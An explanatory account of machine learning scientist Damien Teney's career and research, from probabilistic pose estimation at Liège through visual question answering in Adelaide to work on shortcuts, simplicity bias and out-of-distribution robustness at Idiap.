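# The career and research of Damien Teney, machine learning scientist

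## Doctorate in Liège and first research posts, to 2016

Damien Teney is a Belgian computer scientist who works on machine learning, particularly how well models perform on data unlike their training data. He received a PhD in computer science from the University of Liège in 2013. By May 2014 he was at the University of Bath, and by June 2015 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He then spent about five years at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) in Adelaide. In 2021 he joined the Idiap Research Institute in Martigny, Switzerland, where he heads the machine learning group. Idiap's *Group Leaders* page outlines these posts; the dates for Bath and Pittsburgh come from the addresses on his papers. The University of Adelaide's *Dr Damien Teney* page also lists him as an adjunct lecturer there and a research scientist at Idiap.

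### Four ideas behind the later work

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training uses examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "cow" or "camel". The network computes an answer for each photograph, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the answers are mostly right. The rule for telling cows from camels is then defined by the weights rather than written by a person, and it can be hard to find out what that rule is.

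Researchers usually test the result on photographs held back from the same collection. These are *in-distribution* (ID), meaning that they resemble the training data. Photographs from another country, season or make of camera may differ systematically from the training data, in which case they are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). A good score on the held-back photographs is only weak evidence of good performance on OOD photographs.

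If nearly all the cows in the collection stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, a network can get almost every answer right from the color of the ground. This is a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. A network that relies on this shortcut will label a cow on a beach "camel". The held-back photographs would not have revealed the problem, because the cows in them stand on grass too.

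The rule about animals and the rule about ground both fit the training examples, so something else must determine which one the method learns. This is called *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method arrive at one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the design of the network, the training algorithm, or a constraint that the designer adds on purpose. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images through the 2010s, apply the same small filters at every position in the picture, which builds in the assumption that a cow in the left corner looks like a cow in the right corner. A learning method needs some inductive bias, because without it the method would have no basis for choosing one prediction over another on a picture outside its training set.

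### Liège and Innsbruck

In his doctorate, Teney worked on a problem from robotics using probabilistic models, without neural networks. To pick up a kitchen knife, a robot needs the knife's *pose*, which is its position in three dimensions and its orientation, described by six numbers. In *Probabilistic Models of Visual Appearance for Object Identity, Class, and Pose Inference*, Teney (2013) aimed to recover the pose from ordinary two-dimensional images, without a depth sensor. His adviser was Justus Piater, whose teaching had drawn him to computer vision as a master's student, and his second supervisor was Jacques Verly.

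Many methods of the time found an object by matching its distinctive patches, such as a printed pattern on a box, to stored ones. Plates and pans have no such patches, and researchers often left them out of their evaluations. In the thesis introduction, Teney put part of the blame on benchmark datasets. They made methods comparable, but they also led researchers to focus on the conditions the datasets happened to cover, and a near-perfect score on them was little evidence of how a method would do elsewhere. This criticism is close to the worry about in-distribution testing, though Teney was criticizing the habits of the field and not yet what any one model had learned.

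In *Probabilistic object models for pose estimation in 2D images*, Teney and Piater (2011) estimated pose without matching individual features. They used existing software to reconstruct short three-dimensional edge segments from a single stereo pair of photographs of the object. There were typically 300 to 500 segments, each with a position and a direction. Because the reconstruction is imprecise, they replaced each segment with a small probability distribution around it and summed the distributions. The resulting density is high where the object probably has an edge and low elsewhere. They split each model into one to four parts and built a density $\psi_i$ for each.

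The photograph of the new scene got the same treatment: edge segments, this time in two dimensions, and a density $\phi$ over them. To test a guess $w$ about the pose, the program moves the three-dimensional model into that pose and projects it onto the image plane as a camera would. The result is a predicted density $\psi'_{i,w}$ for each part, and the score depends on how far prediction and observation overlap:

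$$m_i(w) = \int \psi'_{i,w}(x)\,\phi(x)\,dx, \qquad p(w) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{q} m_i(w)$$

Here $x$ ranges over positions and edge directions in the image, and $q$ is the number of parts. A pose scores well if its projected edges fall on observed edges with the same direction. Because the parts' scores are multiplied, a large part, such as the body of a pan, cannot mask the contribution of a small but informative one, such as the handle.

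No formula yields the best $w$ directly, so the program searches at random. It proposes either a small change to the current pose or a very different pose. It accepts changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on. Sixteen searches ran in parallel, and the program kept the best result. This took 20 to 30 seconds per photograph on a desktop computer. The program also needed a rough estimate of the distance between the camera and the object.

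The main test used a plastic pan that a robot gripper turned through a full circle. The method found the pose to within 10 degrees and 30 millimeters in only 20% of cases from one photograph, and in 60% from two. An earlier method that used three-dimensional stereo data from a similar sequence achieved 40–50%. Correct results from a single photograph were mostly for viewpoints close to the one from which the model had been built. Sometimes the software extracted too few edges from the bottom of the pan, and the flat, nearly symmetrical object then fitted the picture almost as well back to front. In one frame, a pose that was wrong by about 80 degrees matched the observations slightly better than a correct one. A more thorough search would not have helped there, because the single photograph was ambiguous.

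Most of the thesis then used example photographs taken at known viewpoints instead of a three-dimensional model. In *Multiview Feature Distributions for Object Detection and Continuous Pose Estimation*, Teney and Piater (2014) measured how each image feature shifts between neighbouring training viewpoints, typically about 20 degrees apart, and used those shifts to generate the views in between. They also used shading, measured as coarse changes in brightness across the image, because edges alone may not reveal the shape or pose of a smooth object. On a standard set of car photographs, they reported a detection rate of 92.5% and a pose accuracy of 91%. The University of Innsbruck's *Probabilistic Models of Appearance for Object Recognition and Pose Estimation* page describes another application, finding a robot's own arm in a picture. The arm's links are smooth and identical, so the method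 used the known limits of the joints to tell the detected links apart.

Teney's later biographies mention Innsbruck only as an affiliation. In his thesis acknowledgements, he thanks Piater for the chance to move there "after a first year at the University of Liège", so Innsbruck was part of the doctorate. It is unclear whether he also held a post there between the degree and Bath.

### Bath

At the University of Bath, Teney's research moved from objects with a fixed shape to ones without. The university's publicly funded project *Acquiring Complete and Editable Outdoor Models from Video and Images* ran from October 2013 to April 2017. It aimed to help film, games and broadcasting companies turn outdoor footage into editable three-dimensional models. Such footage often contains water, smoke and foliage, which researchers call *dynamic textures*. Before a program can model a river, it has to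 work out which pixels belong to it.

The usual tool for motion is *optical flow*, a map of each pixel's displacement from one frame to the next. Most methods for computing it assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. Teney and Matthew Brown pointed out in *Segmentation of Dynamic Scenes with Distributions of Spatiotemporally Oriented Energies* (2014) that this assumption fails when reflections flicker on water or smoke dissipates. They used filters that work on a block of video, with time as the third dimension. A pattern that drifts to the right traces a slanted structure through the block, and the slant depends on the pattern's speed. A bank of filters tuned to different slants can therefore record several kinds of motion around a pixel at once. The method used no training examples, and Teney and Brown reported the best results to that date on one dataset of dynamic textures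 and one of moving objects.

Without examples, though, a program has no basis for grouping the still trunk and the swaying branches as one tree. In *Learning Similarity Metrics for Dynamic Scene Segmentation* (2015), Teney, Brown, Dimitry Kit and Peter Hall asked whether it could learn such groupings from videos that people had segmented by hand. The paper was part of the outdoor-models project, whose principal investigator was Hall. It already gave Teney's address as Carnegie Mellon.

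They took over an existing algorithm that starts from single pixels and keeps merging the two most similar neighboring regions. Everything then hangs on the measure of similarity. Each region has a description $x$ of 175 numbers, 30 for color and 145 for the filter responses, and the distance between two regions is

$$d_L^2(x_1,x_2) = \lVert Lx_1 - Lx_2 \rVert^2$$

where the matrix $L$ decides how much each number, and each combination of numbers, counts. To learn $L$, they ran the merging process on the hand-segmented videos, allowed only merges that agreed with the human segmentation, and collected the pairs of regions that came up along the way. Pairs from the same human segment should have a distance below some threshold, other pairs a distance above it, with a margin on either side. The training algorithm adjusts $L$ and the threshold whenever a pair violates this. If $L$ has fewer rows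 than columns it also shortens the descriptions, and they cut the memory needed by a factor of more than ten with a modest loss of accuracy.

For the main test, they used 100 grayscale collages of fire, water, smoke and vegetation, and scored the results with the Rand index, the share of pixel pairs on which the program's segmentation matches the human annotation. Gray levels alone gave 59.9%. Adding the motion filters raised the score to 72.7%, and learning the distance raised it to 89.7%, or 90.2% with labels for the type of texture. The best earlier method had reached 89.4%, but it needed a manual starting point. The learned distance therefore improved the score more than the filters did, at least on collages made from the same sort of material as the training set.

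Results were more mixed in a smaller experiment with only nine videos, mostly of rigid objects. The learned distance still improved the average, from 78.8% to 83.0%, but it did badly on a video of a hand. Color and texture alone were enough to segment that video perfectly, but training on the other videos had led the algorithm to give appearance little weight. Teney and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on a tiny dataset. That is surely part of the reason, but the hand video also differed in type from the videos on which the rule was learned and had worked. They ended the paper by noting the "obvious bias" in human annotations and in each dataset, and named performance across datasets as a subject for future work.

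### Carnegie Mellon

As a postdoctoral researcher with Martial Hebert in Pittsburgh, Teney incorporated the motion filters into neural networks. Networks that received raw video were poor at detecting motion, so researchers commonly computed optical flow with a separate program and fed it in. In *Learning to Extract Motion from Videos in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Teney and Hebert (2016) wanted a network that could learn to compute optical flow itself, from very few examples.

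They addressed this by deciding in advance what the network should ignore. The input is typically three consecutive grayscale frames. The network first subtracts the local brightness and divides by the local contrast, since neither is relevant to motion. It then applies filters over space and time, which are much like the ones from Bath except that their values are learned in training. Squaring the filter responses makes a change from dark to bright count the same as one from bright to dark, and taking the maximum over a small window makes the exact position of an edge matter less. Another step evens out differences in texture strength. The last layers score a range of candidate speeds and directions at each pixel and convert the scores into a displacement.

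The strictest constraint is that if the video rotates by, say, 30 degrees, the estimated motion should rotate by the same angle. An ordinary network would have to learn this from examples in every orientation. Teney and Hebert arranged the filters in groups, one for each of 12 directions, and made the groups rotated copies of one another. The network stores one version and generates the rest, which reduces the number of filters to learn in one layer by a factor of 24.

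Eight short sequences from Middlebury, a standard optical-flow benchmark, were then enough for training. FlowNet, a rival network from the same period with a more conventional design, needed tens of thousands of images. To see which components mattered, Teney and Hebert removed them one at a time and retrained on three sequences. Training did not converge in a reasonable time when they removed either the rotation constraint or the squaring. Removing the contrast step made almost no difference. When they fixed the first filters by hand, as in classical methods, the average error rose from 0.66 to 0.78 pixels, so the network worked better when its structure was built in and the details were learned.

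The network's error on Middlebury's hidden test data was 0.70 pixels, compared with 1.24 for a recent filter-based method without learning. Teney and Hebert call this comparable to classical methods, which is a little generous, since two classical methods in their comparison had errors of 0.41 and 0.56. The network did badly on Sintel, a benchmark made from an animated film with much faster motion, where its error was 9.36 pixels and FlowNet's was 4.44. They attributed this to the filter-based approach itself, which captures local motion and cannot follow an object that moves far between frames. Unlike ordinary optical flow, the network could detect two motions at the same pixel, for example when a person walks behind a fence.

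The rotation constraint is an inductive bias by the definition above, though the term does not occur in the paper. Before training begins, it rules out every solution that treats one direction differently from another. With three training sequences, the network learned only when the constraint was applied. FlowNet learned without it, but from far more data, and the assumptions that suited Middlebury's small motions were of little use on Sintel. In an undated profile written after the move to Adelaide, Teney described this line of work as finding ways to "encode vision-specific knowledge" in networks to make them easier to train. Inductive biases also appear in the title of a 2025 paper in ML Anthology's *Teney, Damien* list, but the 2016 work is only partly related to it, because Teney and Hebert chose their constraints by hand, from what was known about motion, to reduce the training data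 needed. In Adelaide, Teney turned first to a different task, answering questions about images.

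## Adelaide: answering questions about images, then testing what models had learned, 2016 to 2021

By September 2016, Teney was publishing from the University of Adelaide, where he worked at the Australian Centre for Visual Technologies. In a profile from that period, he gave his position as research associate. The center's director, Anton van den Hengel, co-wrote most of the papers described below. The center became the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) in early 2018, with money from the university and the South Australian government, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2018*. Van den Hengel also became director of the new institute, iTnews reported in *Adelaide to open a machine learning institute*.

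### Answering questions about images

In visual question answering (VQA), a program is given an image and must answer a free-form question about it, such as "What color is the hydrant?" Most systems of the time chose their answers from a fixed list of a few thousand words and short phrases. Several people had answered each question in the dataset. A program's answer earned full credit if at least three of them had given it, and partial credit if one or two had.

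The task's weakness is that a network can guess the answers to many questions without using the image. For example, most questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" have the answer "yes". This is the same kind of shortcut as telling cows from camels by the ground, except that the clue is in the wording of the question.

Teney, Liu and van den Hengel (2016), in *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering*, used clip-art scenes so that the model did not have to recognize the objects. They represented each scene as a graph of objects linked by their relative positions, and each question as a graph of words linked by grammar. A neural network learned to match the words with the objects. Accuracy on the standard multiple-choice test rose from 71.2% to 74.4%. A harder test paired each scene with a nearly identical one in which the same yes/no question had the opposite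 answer, and gave credit only when both answers were right. A program that ignores the scene scores zero on this test because it gives the same answer for both scenes. The score on the harder test rose from 34.7% to 39.1%.

### Bottom-up and top-down attention

With real photographs, a program also has to find the part of the picture that matters. Most systems divided the image into a grid of equal cells, which could easily cut an object in half. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, replaced the cells with regions that follow the objects. Peter Anderson, of the Australian National University, did the work as an intern at Microsoft, and Teney was one of seven authors. For VQA, the method works as follows:

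1. An object detector proposes regions of the image. It has learned from photographs in which people had marked objects and their attributes. It selects up to 100 boxes, which may overlap, and describes box $i$ by a vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers. This is the "bottom-up" part, because it depends only on the image.
2. A second network converts the question into a vector $q$.
3. A small network computes a score $a_i$ for each region from $v_i$ and $q$ together. This is the "top-down" part, because the question determines which regions count.
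4. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to sum the region vectors:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

5. It combines $\hat{v}$ with the question vector, gives every candidate answer a score, and outputs the highest.

The detector stays fixed while the rest of the system trains on questions and answers. Nobody labels the region that matters for a question, so the network has to learn the weights from the answers alone.

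Suppose an image has three regions, a red cup, a brown table and a grey dog, and each region's vector has only two numbers, one for "red" and one for "brown". The numbers in real region vectors don't have such clear meanings. The cup is $(0.9, 0.1)$, the table $(0.2, 0.8)$ and the dog $(0.1, 0.5)$. For the question "What color is the cup?", the scores might be 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the weighted sum is about $(0.66, 0.31)$, which points to "red". For a question about the table, the first two scores might swap, and the sum becomes $(0.36, 0.60)$, which points to "brown". A plain average of the regions would be $(0.40, 0.47)$ for both questions.

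Anderson and colleagues reached 63.2% on the validation questions of VQA v2, the standard dataset, with these regions, compared with 59.4% with their best grid. They won the 2017 VQA Challenge with a score of 70.34% by combining 30 copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point. The next-best entry in their comparison scored 68.09%. The same regions also improved image captioning, where the weights change with each word of the caption.

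Teney's main contribution seems to have been the network that turns image regions and a question into an answer. For its details, Anderson and colleagues refer readers to a companion paper, *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), which credits the region features to Anderson's paper. Teney and colleagues report using more than 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to test one design choice after another. Some of the choices that mattered were quite mundane. For example, accuracy fell from 63.15% to 60.47% when the network was trained to treat only one answer as correct, instead of giving partial credit based on the annotators' answers.

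In another of these experiments, Teney and colleagues replaced the network that processes the question word by word with a plain average of the word vectors, and accuracy fell only to 62.53%. An average discards word order, so the winning model was apparently making little use of it. They also tested the model on pairs of images that shared a question but had different answers. It was right on both images in only about 35% of pairs, a figure they called "more representative of our current state of progress on VQA".

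Language was part of the difficulty, so Teney, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *V-PROM*, built a reasoning test without it. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of photographs with the last one missing. All three rows follow the same rule, such as a count that goes up by one, and the program picks the missing photograph from eight candidates. The best model got 61.3% right, compared with 77.8% for people and 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy dropped when models had to generalize, for instance from counts of one to five in training to counts of six to ten in the test. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) still used the dataset.

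### What was wrong with the standard test

A more direct test of the guessing shortcut, called VQA-CP for "changing priors", already existed. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) had made it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by rearranging existing VQA data. They sorted the questions into types by their first few words, such as "What color is the", and grouped questions of the same type that had the same answer. They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, choosing the groups so that nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training. As a result, "tennis" may be the usual answer to "What sport" questions in training and "skiing" the usual one in the test.

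Existing models did badly on VQA-CP. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge scored 59.71% on VQA v2 but 36.33% on the version of VQA-CP made from the same data. Always giving the most common training answer for the question type scored 32.06% and 8.76%, respectively.

Over the next two years, researchers published many methods designed for VQA-CP, and scores rose. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) argued that much of this progress was illusory. Teney started the project, designed its methods, ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. His co-authors included van den Hengel and Ehsan Abbasnejad, a regular collaborator at AIML in these years. The paper criticized three common practices.

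Most methods relied on knowing how Agrawal and colleagues had built the test. If the answer to a type of question is mostly "no" in training, it is mostly "yes" in the test. A method can exploit this reversal directly or push the network away from whatever answer the wording suggests. But an OOD test is supposed to represent a change that nobody has foreseen, and there is no reason to expect a method made for this one reversal to work when the misleading pattern is elsewhere, such as in the images.

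Many researchers also used the test score to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. VQA-CP came without a validation set, the separate set of questions normally used for such choices. Choosing by test score is bad practice on any benchmark, but it does more harm on VQA-CP. Settings that suit the training data will roughly suit the test data when the two are alike, but on VQA-CP the best settings for each can be very different. Choosing by test score therefore gives the method information about how the answers have shifted, even if its designer never meant to use it.

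Researchers missed the damage because they checked in-distribution performance by retraining the method on VQA v2 and testing the new copy there. In VQA v2, each question comes with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common, leaving little imbalance for a method to reverse. A method that does badly on ordinary questions after training on VQA-CP can look fine after this retraining. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set and tested the same trained model on both those questions and the VQA-CP test set. Teney and van den Hengel (2019) had already held out the same number for validation in *Actively Seeking and Learning from Live Data*.

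To show how much these practices could inflate a score, they tried some deliberately useless methods. One counts how often each answer occurs in training for each type of question, then answers at random with those frequencies reversed. If the training answers are 90% "no" and 10% "yes", it answers "yes" 90% of the time. It ignores the image and all but the first few words of the question. Another takes a standard trained network, the one with bottom-up and top-down attention, and discards its highest-scoring answer.

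| Method | Yes/no, held-out training questions | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 70.10% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% |
| Random, reversed frequencies | 55.36% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
| Standard network | 79.45% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| Standard network, top answer crossed out | 44.12% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |

Reversed random guessing beat every published method in the paper's comparison on yes/no questions, where the best score was 72.78%, and on number questions, where it was 31.12%. It did very poorly on the remaining questions, such as "What is on the table?", which have too many possible answers for random guesses to succeed often. One consequence, mentioned in a footnote, is that a network may do best on this test before it has learned anything.

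A third method, closer to published work, also paired each question with the wrong image during training and penalized the network for still giving the right answer. A strong penalty raised the overall test score from 38.82% to 55.37%, above the best published result of 52.01%. On the held-out questions, the same model fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. Most papers would have reported the result after retraining on VQA v2, where the drop was smaller, from 59.93% to 57.24%.

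Some methods for VQA-CP still have value. With a weaker penalty, the third method also raised accuracy on the "other" questions, which are hard to game, from 43.95% to 45.99%. Teney and colleagues saw signs of a real improvement, but it was modest, since accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind fell from 55.66% to 53.40%. They recommended that researchers keep using VQA-CP but concentrate on the "other" questions, test the same model on both kinds of data, and repeat runs with different random seeds. For future benchmarks, they wanted several kinds and degrees of shift instead of one. Teney had complained in his thesis that benchmarks narrowed what researchers worked on, and here he could measure how much a benchmark score differed from the ability it was supposed to measure.

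### Two proposed remedies

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel also proposed methods in 2020, based on the argument that more data of the same kind cannot separate a shortcut from the intended rule, so the missing information has to come from outside that data.

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, looked for it in the way the data divide into groups. Suppose one group of annotators mostly picked pictures of tennis for their "What sport" questions and another group mostly picked football. The link from the wording to "tennis" then holds in one group and fails in the other, while the link from a visible racket to "tennis" holds in both. Researchers normally shuffle all the examples together, which throws this difference away. The method keeps the groups, or *environments*, apart. All environments share a network $f_\theta$ that extracts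 features from the input $x$, but each environment $e$ has its own final classifier $W_e$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{e}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in T_e} L\big(W_e f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e(W_e)$$

where $T_e$ is the data of environment $e$, $y$ is the correct answer, $L$ measures the error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. That term grows when the classifiers differ from one another. A feature that calls for one classifier in the tennis group and another in the football group is therefore costly, and the shared network learns to rely on features that work the same way everywhere. At test time, the program uses the average of the classifiers.

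On the "other" questions of VQA-CP, accuracy rose from 43.33% to 48.06%, and in-distribution accuracy fell by less than a point. Random groups gave almost no gain, at 43.51%, which supports the claim that the benefit comes from the choice of groups. But the best groups came from the same question types that Agrawal and colleagues had used to build the test. This is the first practice that Teney and colleagues criticized, as they acknowledged in both papers. Clustering the questions automatically, without those labels, gave 46.35%, which is probably the fairer figure. The gains elsewhere were smaller. On GQA, another VQA dataset, the method helped when training data were scarce but not with the full training set.

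The other remedy uses *counterfactual pairs*, which are two nearly identical examples with different correct answers. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, made such pairs for VQA from records of where people had looked while answering. They removed those regions from the image and marked every answer as wrong. A simple way to use the altered examples is to add them to the training set. Gradient supervision goes further and uses the difference between the two members of a pair. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the original and the altered input, then $x_j - x_i$ is the change that ought to matter. The network's gradient $g_i$ at $x_i$ is the direction in which its output changes fastest. An extra term in training pulls the two directions together:

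$$L_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g_i\cdot(x_j-x_i)}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert}$$

It is 0 when they line up and 1 when they are at right angles.

On VQA-CP, this raised the overall score only from 46.0% to 46.8% compared with adding the altered examples alone. On a new test that kept only the image regions people had looked at, the score rose from 44.2% to 46.2%. Both gains came mainly from yes/no questions. Accuracy fell slightly in both tests on the "other" questions, which Teney and colleagues considered more trustworthy, so the VQA evidence for the method is weak.

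The results on text were better. On film reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse the verdict, accuracy was 55.3% without rewritten reviews in the training data, 88.7% with them, and 91.2% when gradient supervision was added. Most of the improvement came from adding the rewritten reviews. Gradient supervision also helped on reviews from other sources, such as Yelp, where accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.8%. With randomly matched pairs, the model did little better than chance on the film reviews.

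By 2021, models that trained first on large collections of images and text, and only then on VQA, had taken the lead on VQA v2. The comparison in *Check It Again* (2021) included one of them, LXMERT. General-purpose models that accept images and text together, and write their answers instead of choosing from a list, have since replaced the specialized VQA systems. VQA-CP still has an entry in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine images and text. The limitation it lists is that the test covers only one kind of shift, in how the wording of a question relates to its answer. Teney and colleagues had pointed this out in 2020.

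## Idiap from 2021: research on robustness, and public statements on reliability

Teney moved to Martigny in May 2021 to head Idiap's machine learning group. Idiap is an independent, non-profit research institute founded in 1991 by the Swiss canton of Valais, the city of Martigny, the technical university EPFL, the University of Geneva and the telecom company Swisscom. Idiap's *Scientific Report 2021* (2022) lists 14 research groups and about 150 staff. Public funding covered 40–45% of the budget, and the rest came from competitive grants and industry. According to Idiap, Teney's predecessor, François Fleuret, led the group from 2007 to June 2020, then became a professor at the University of Geneva. Teney had to build a new team. He also kept a link with Adelaide, where he is an adjunct lecturer, and two of his papers from 2021 and 2022 list both institutions.

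In Adelaide, Teney's methods for addressing shortcuts needed extra information during training, such as groups of examples or counterfactual pairs. At Idiap, he studied how to address shortcuts without this information.

### Simplicity bias

Common neural networks tend to fit data with simple functions and ignore more complex patterns that predict equally well, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. Researchers had often credited it with helping networks do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also do harm. The paper's opening example is telling white swans from bears. Color alone gives the right answer for almost every picture except those of polar bears. Shape works for polar bears too, but it requires a more complicated rule.

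They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the two classes. Suppose a feature is a single number that is negative for every bear and positive for every swan. One cut separates them. If bears and swans instead alternate in five bands along the scale, separating them takes four cuts, so the feature is more complex.

Shah and colleagues joined pairs of small images to test which kind of feature neural networks rely on. In one class, a handwritten 0 sat above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 sat above a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label. After training the networks, they shuffled the digits among the test images, and accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling the vehicles instead made no difference, so the networks were not using them. On some of their artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature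 even when the complex ones predicted better.

### Training a set of different models

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) tried to make networks learn patterns that they normally miss. Retraining from another random starting point does not help, because the new network learns the same simple pattern. The researchers therefore trained many classifiers side by side and penalized similarity between their gradients. Teney's 2020 method, gradient supervision, had pulled a network's gradient toward a direction known to matter, but the new method does not require knowing which direction matters.

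Training minimizes

$$\sum_i R_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h^k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h^k)$$

where $R_i$ is the training error of model $i$, $h^k$ describes training example $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla g_i(h^k)$ shows how strongly the model's top score depends on each part of the input. Suppose that the input has just two numbers, one for the digit and one for the vehicle. Two models that both use only the digit have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and their product is 1. If one of them switches to the vehicle, its gradient becomes $(0,1)$ and the product drops to 0. The first term in the formula still requires both to predict the training labels. The models therefore agree on the training examples, but their predictions drift apart as the test images become less like those examples.

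The main test used collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, every tile predicted the label. Each of the four test sets kept one tile informative and randomized the other three, to show which tiles a model relies on. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in the collection on each test set. The top row gives the accuracy of networks trained with only that tile informative, which is roughly the highest this type of network can achieve.

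| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one tile informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Standard, 32 models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| With the penalty, 32 models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| With the penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All 32 standard models used the digit, and without it they did no better than guessing. With the penalty, the collection included models that used each of the other tiles.

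The gains on photographs were smaller. In one dataset, people climb on rock in the training images and on ice in the test images, and the setting changes similarly for five other activities. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, but two existing techniques already reached 67.0%. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best model's average accuracy across the four styles rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

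These figures assume that the best model can be identified, and Teney and colleagues identified it by its test score. Teney had criticized VQA researchers in 2020 for using test scores this way. Here, he and his colleagues disclosed the practice and presented the result as an upper limit on what a good selection method could achieve. To check whether the choice was just luck, they took the model that did best on paintings and tested how well it detected horses and people in a separate collection of photographs. It scored 79.7 on a 100-point measure of detection quality, compared with 74.6 for the best model trained without the penalty.

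An ordinary validation set is not enough to make this choice, because a model that uses a shortcut, such as the grass in pictures of cows, can do as well on held-out pictures as one that recognizes the animal. The choice requires outside information, such as a few labeled OOD examples or an expert's inspection of what each model uses. The method still needs this information, but only after training.

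### Underspecification

The example of cows on grass is a case of *underspecification*, in which many models fit the data equally well but behave differently on new kinds of data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had found it in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

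Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, proposed a way to measure it. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models that a given network design can represent. Let $\mathcal{H}'$ be the largest subset whose members have low error on both the training and the validation data but almost always disagree with one another on OOD data. The degree of underspecification is

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H}')}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H})}$$

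This definition is hard to take literally. It is for tasks with two possible labels, where three models cannot all disagree because at least two must give the same answer. Nobody can compute these volumes for a real network, either. In practice, Teney and colleagues used the weaker condition that the models' gradients be at right angles, and took the number of models they could train under it as a sign of how underspecified the task is. They left a proper test of this measure to future work.

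An image has thousands of pixels, so each model can satisfy the right-angle condition by relying on a few pixels of its own, which has little to do with the content of the picture. To prevent this, they used unlabeled images to fit a simple model of how natural images vary. They then penalized any part of a gradient that pointed to a change outside that range, such as one isolated pixel turning white. On the collages, eight models were now enough. After some further training of each model on the parts of the image it relied on most, the best ones averaged 84.8% over the four test sets, close to the maximum of 85.5%. The older penalty had reached only 79.2% with 128 models.

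They also used Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumors and the test images come from hospitals not seen in training. Standard training reached 68.4% accuracy on the test hospital. The best of 12 models reached 74.6% with the right-angle condition alone and 81.6% with both constraints. They again used the test labels to pick the best model, and the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. But a few labels may be enough to choose a model, because accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, tracked accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

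### Can ordinary accuracy predict robustness?

If this is right, a good ID score is weak evidence of good OOD performance. Large comparisons had suggested the opposite. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that the two rise together across models on nearly every benchmark they tried. Wenzel and colleagues found a less regular pattern in 2022, but no case in which models with higher ID accuracy did worse on OOD data. They advised people who wanted robust models to focus on reducing ID error.

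Teney, Oh and colleagues disputed this advice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). Improving ID performance can reduce OOD performance. Suppose that an animal's shape gives the right label 90% of the time everywhere, while the background gives it 95% of the time in the training collection and 30% elsewhere. A model that switches from shape to background gains five percentage points on ID data and loses sixty on OOD data. The researchers examined whether this happens with datasets that people actually use.

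They returned to Camelyon17 and took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points. They retrained the last layer of each one many times, for one to ten passes through the data, with and without the diversity penalty from 2021. For nearly all ten networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, at least over part of the range. The pattern was faint with standard training, where ID accuracy hardly varied, and obvious with the penalty. In several cases, both accuracies rose at first, but with more training OOD accuracy began to fall while ID accuracy kept rising.

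Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the standard models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trend disappeared. The models formed a vertical line, with the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset. Researchers who discard every model with a less than excellent ID score are also bound to miss the trade-off. Four of five further datasets, tested without the diversity penalty, showed it to varying degrees.

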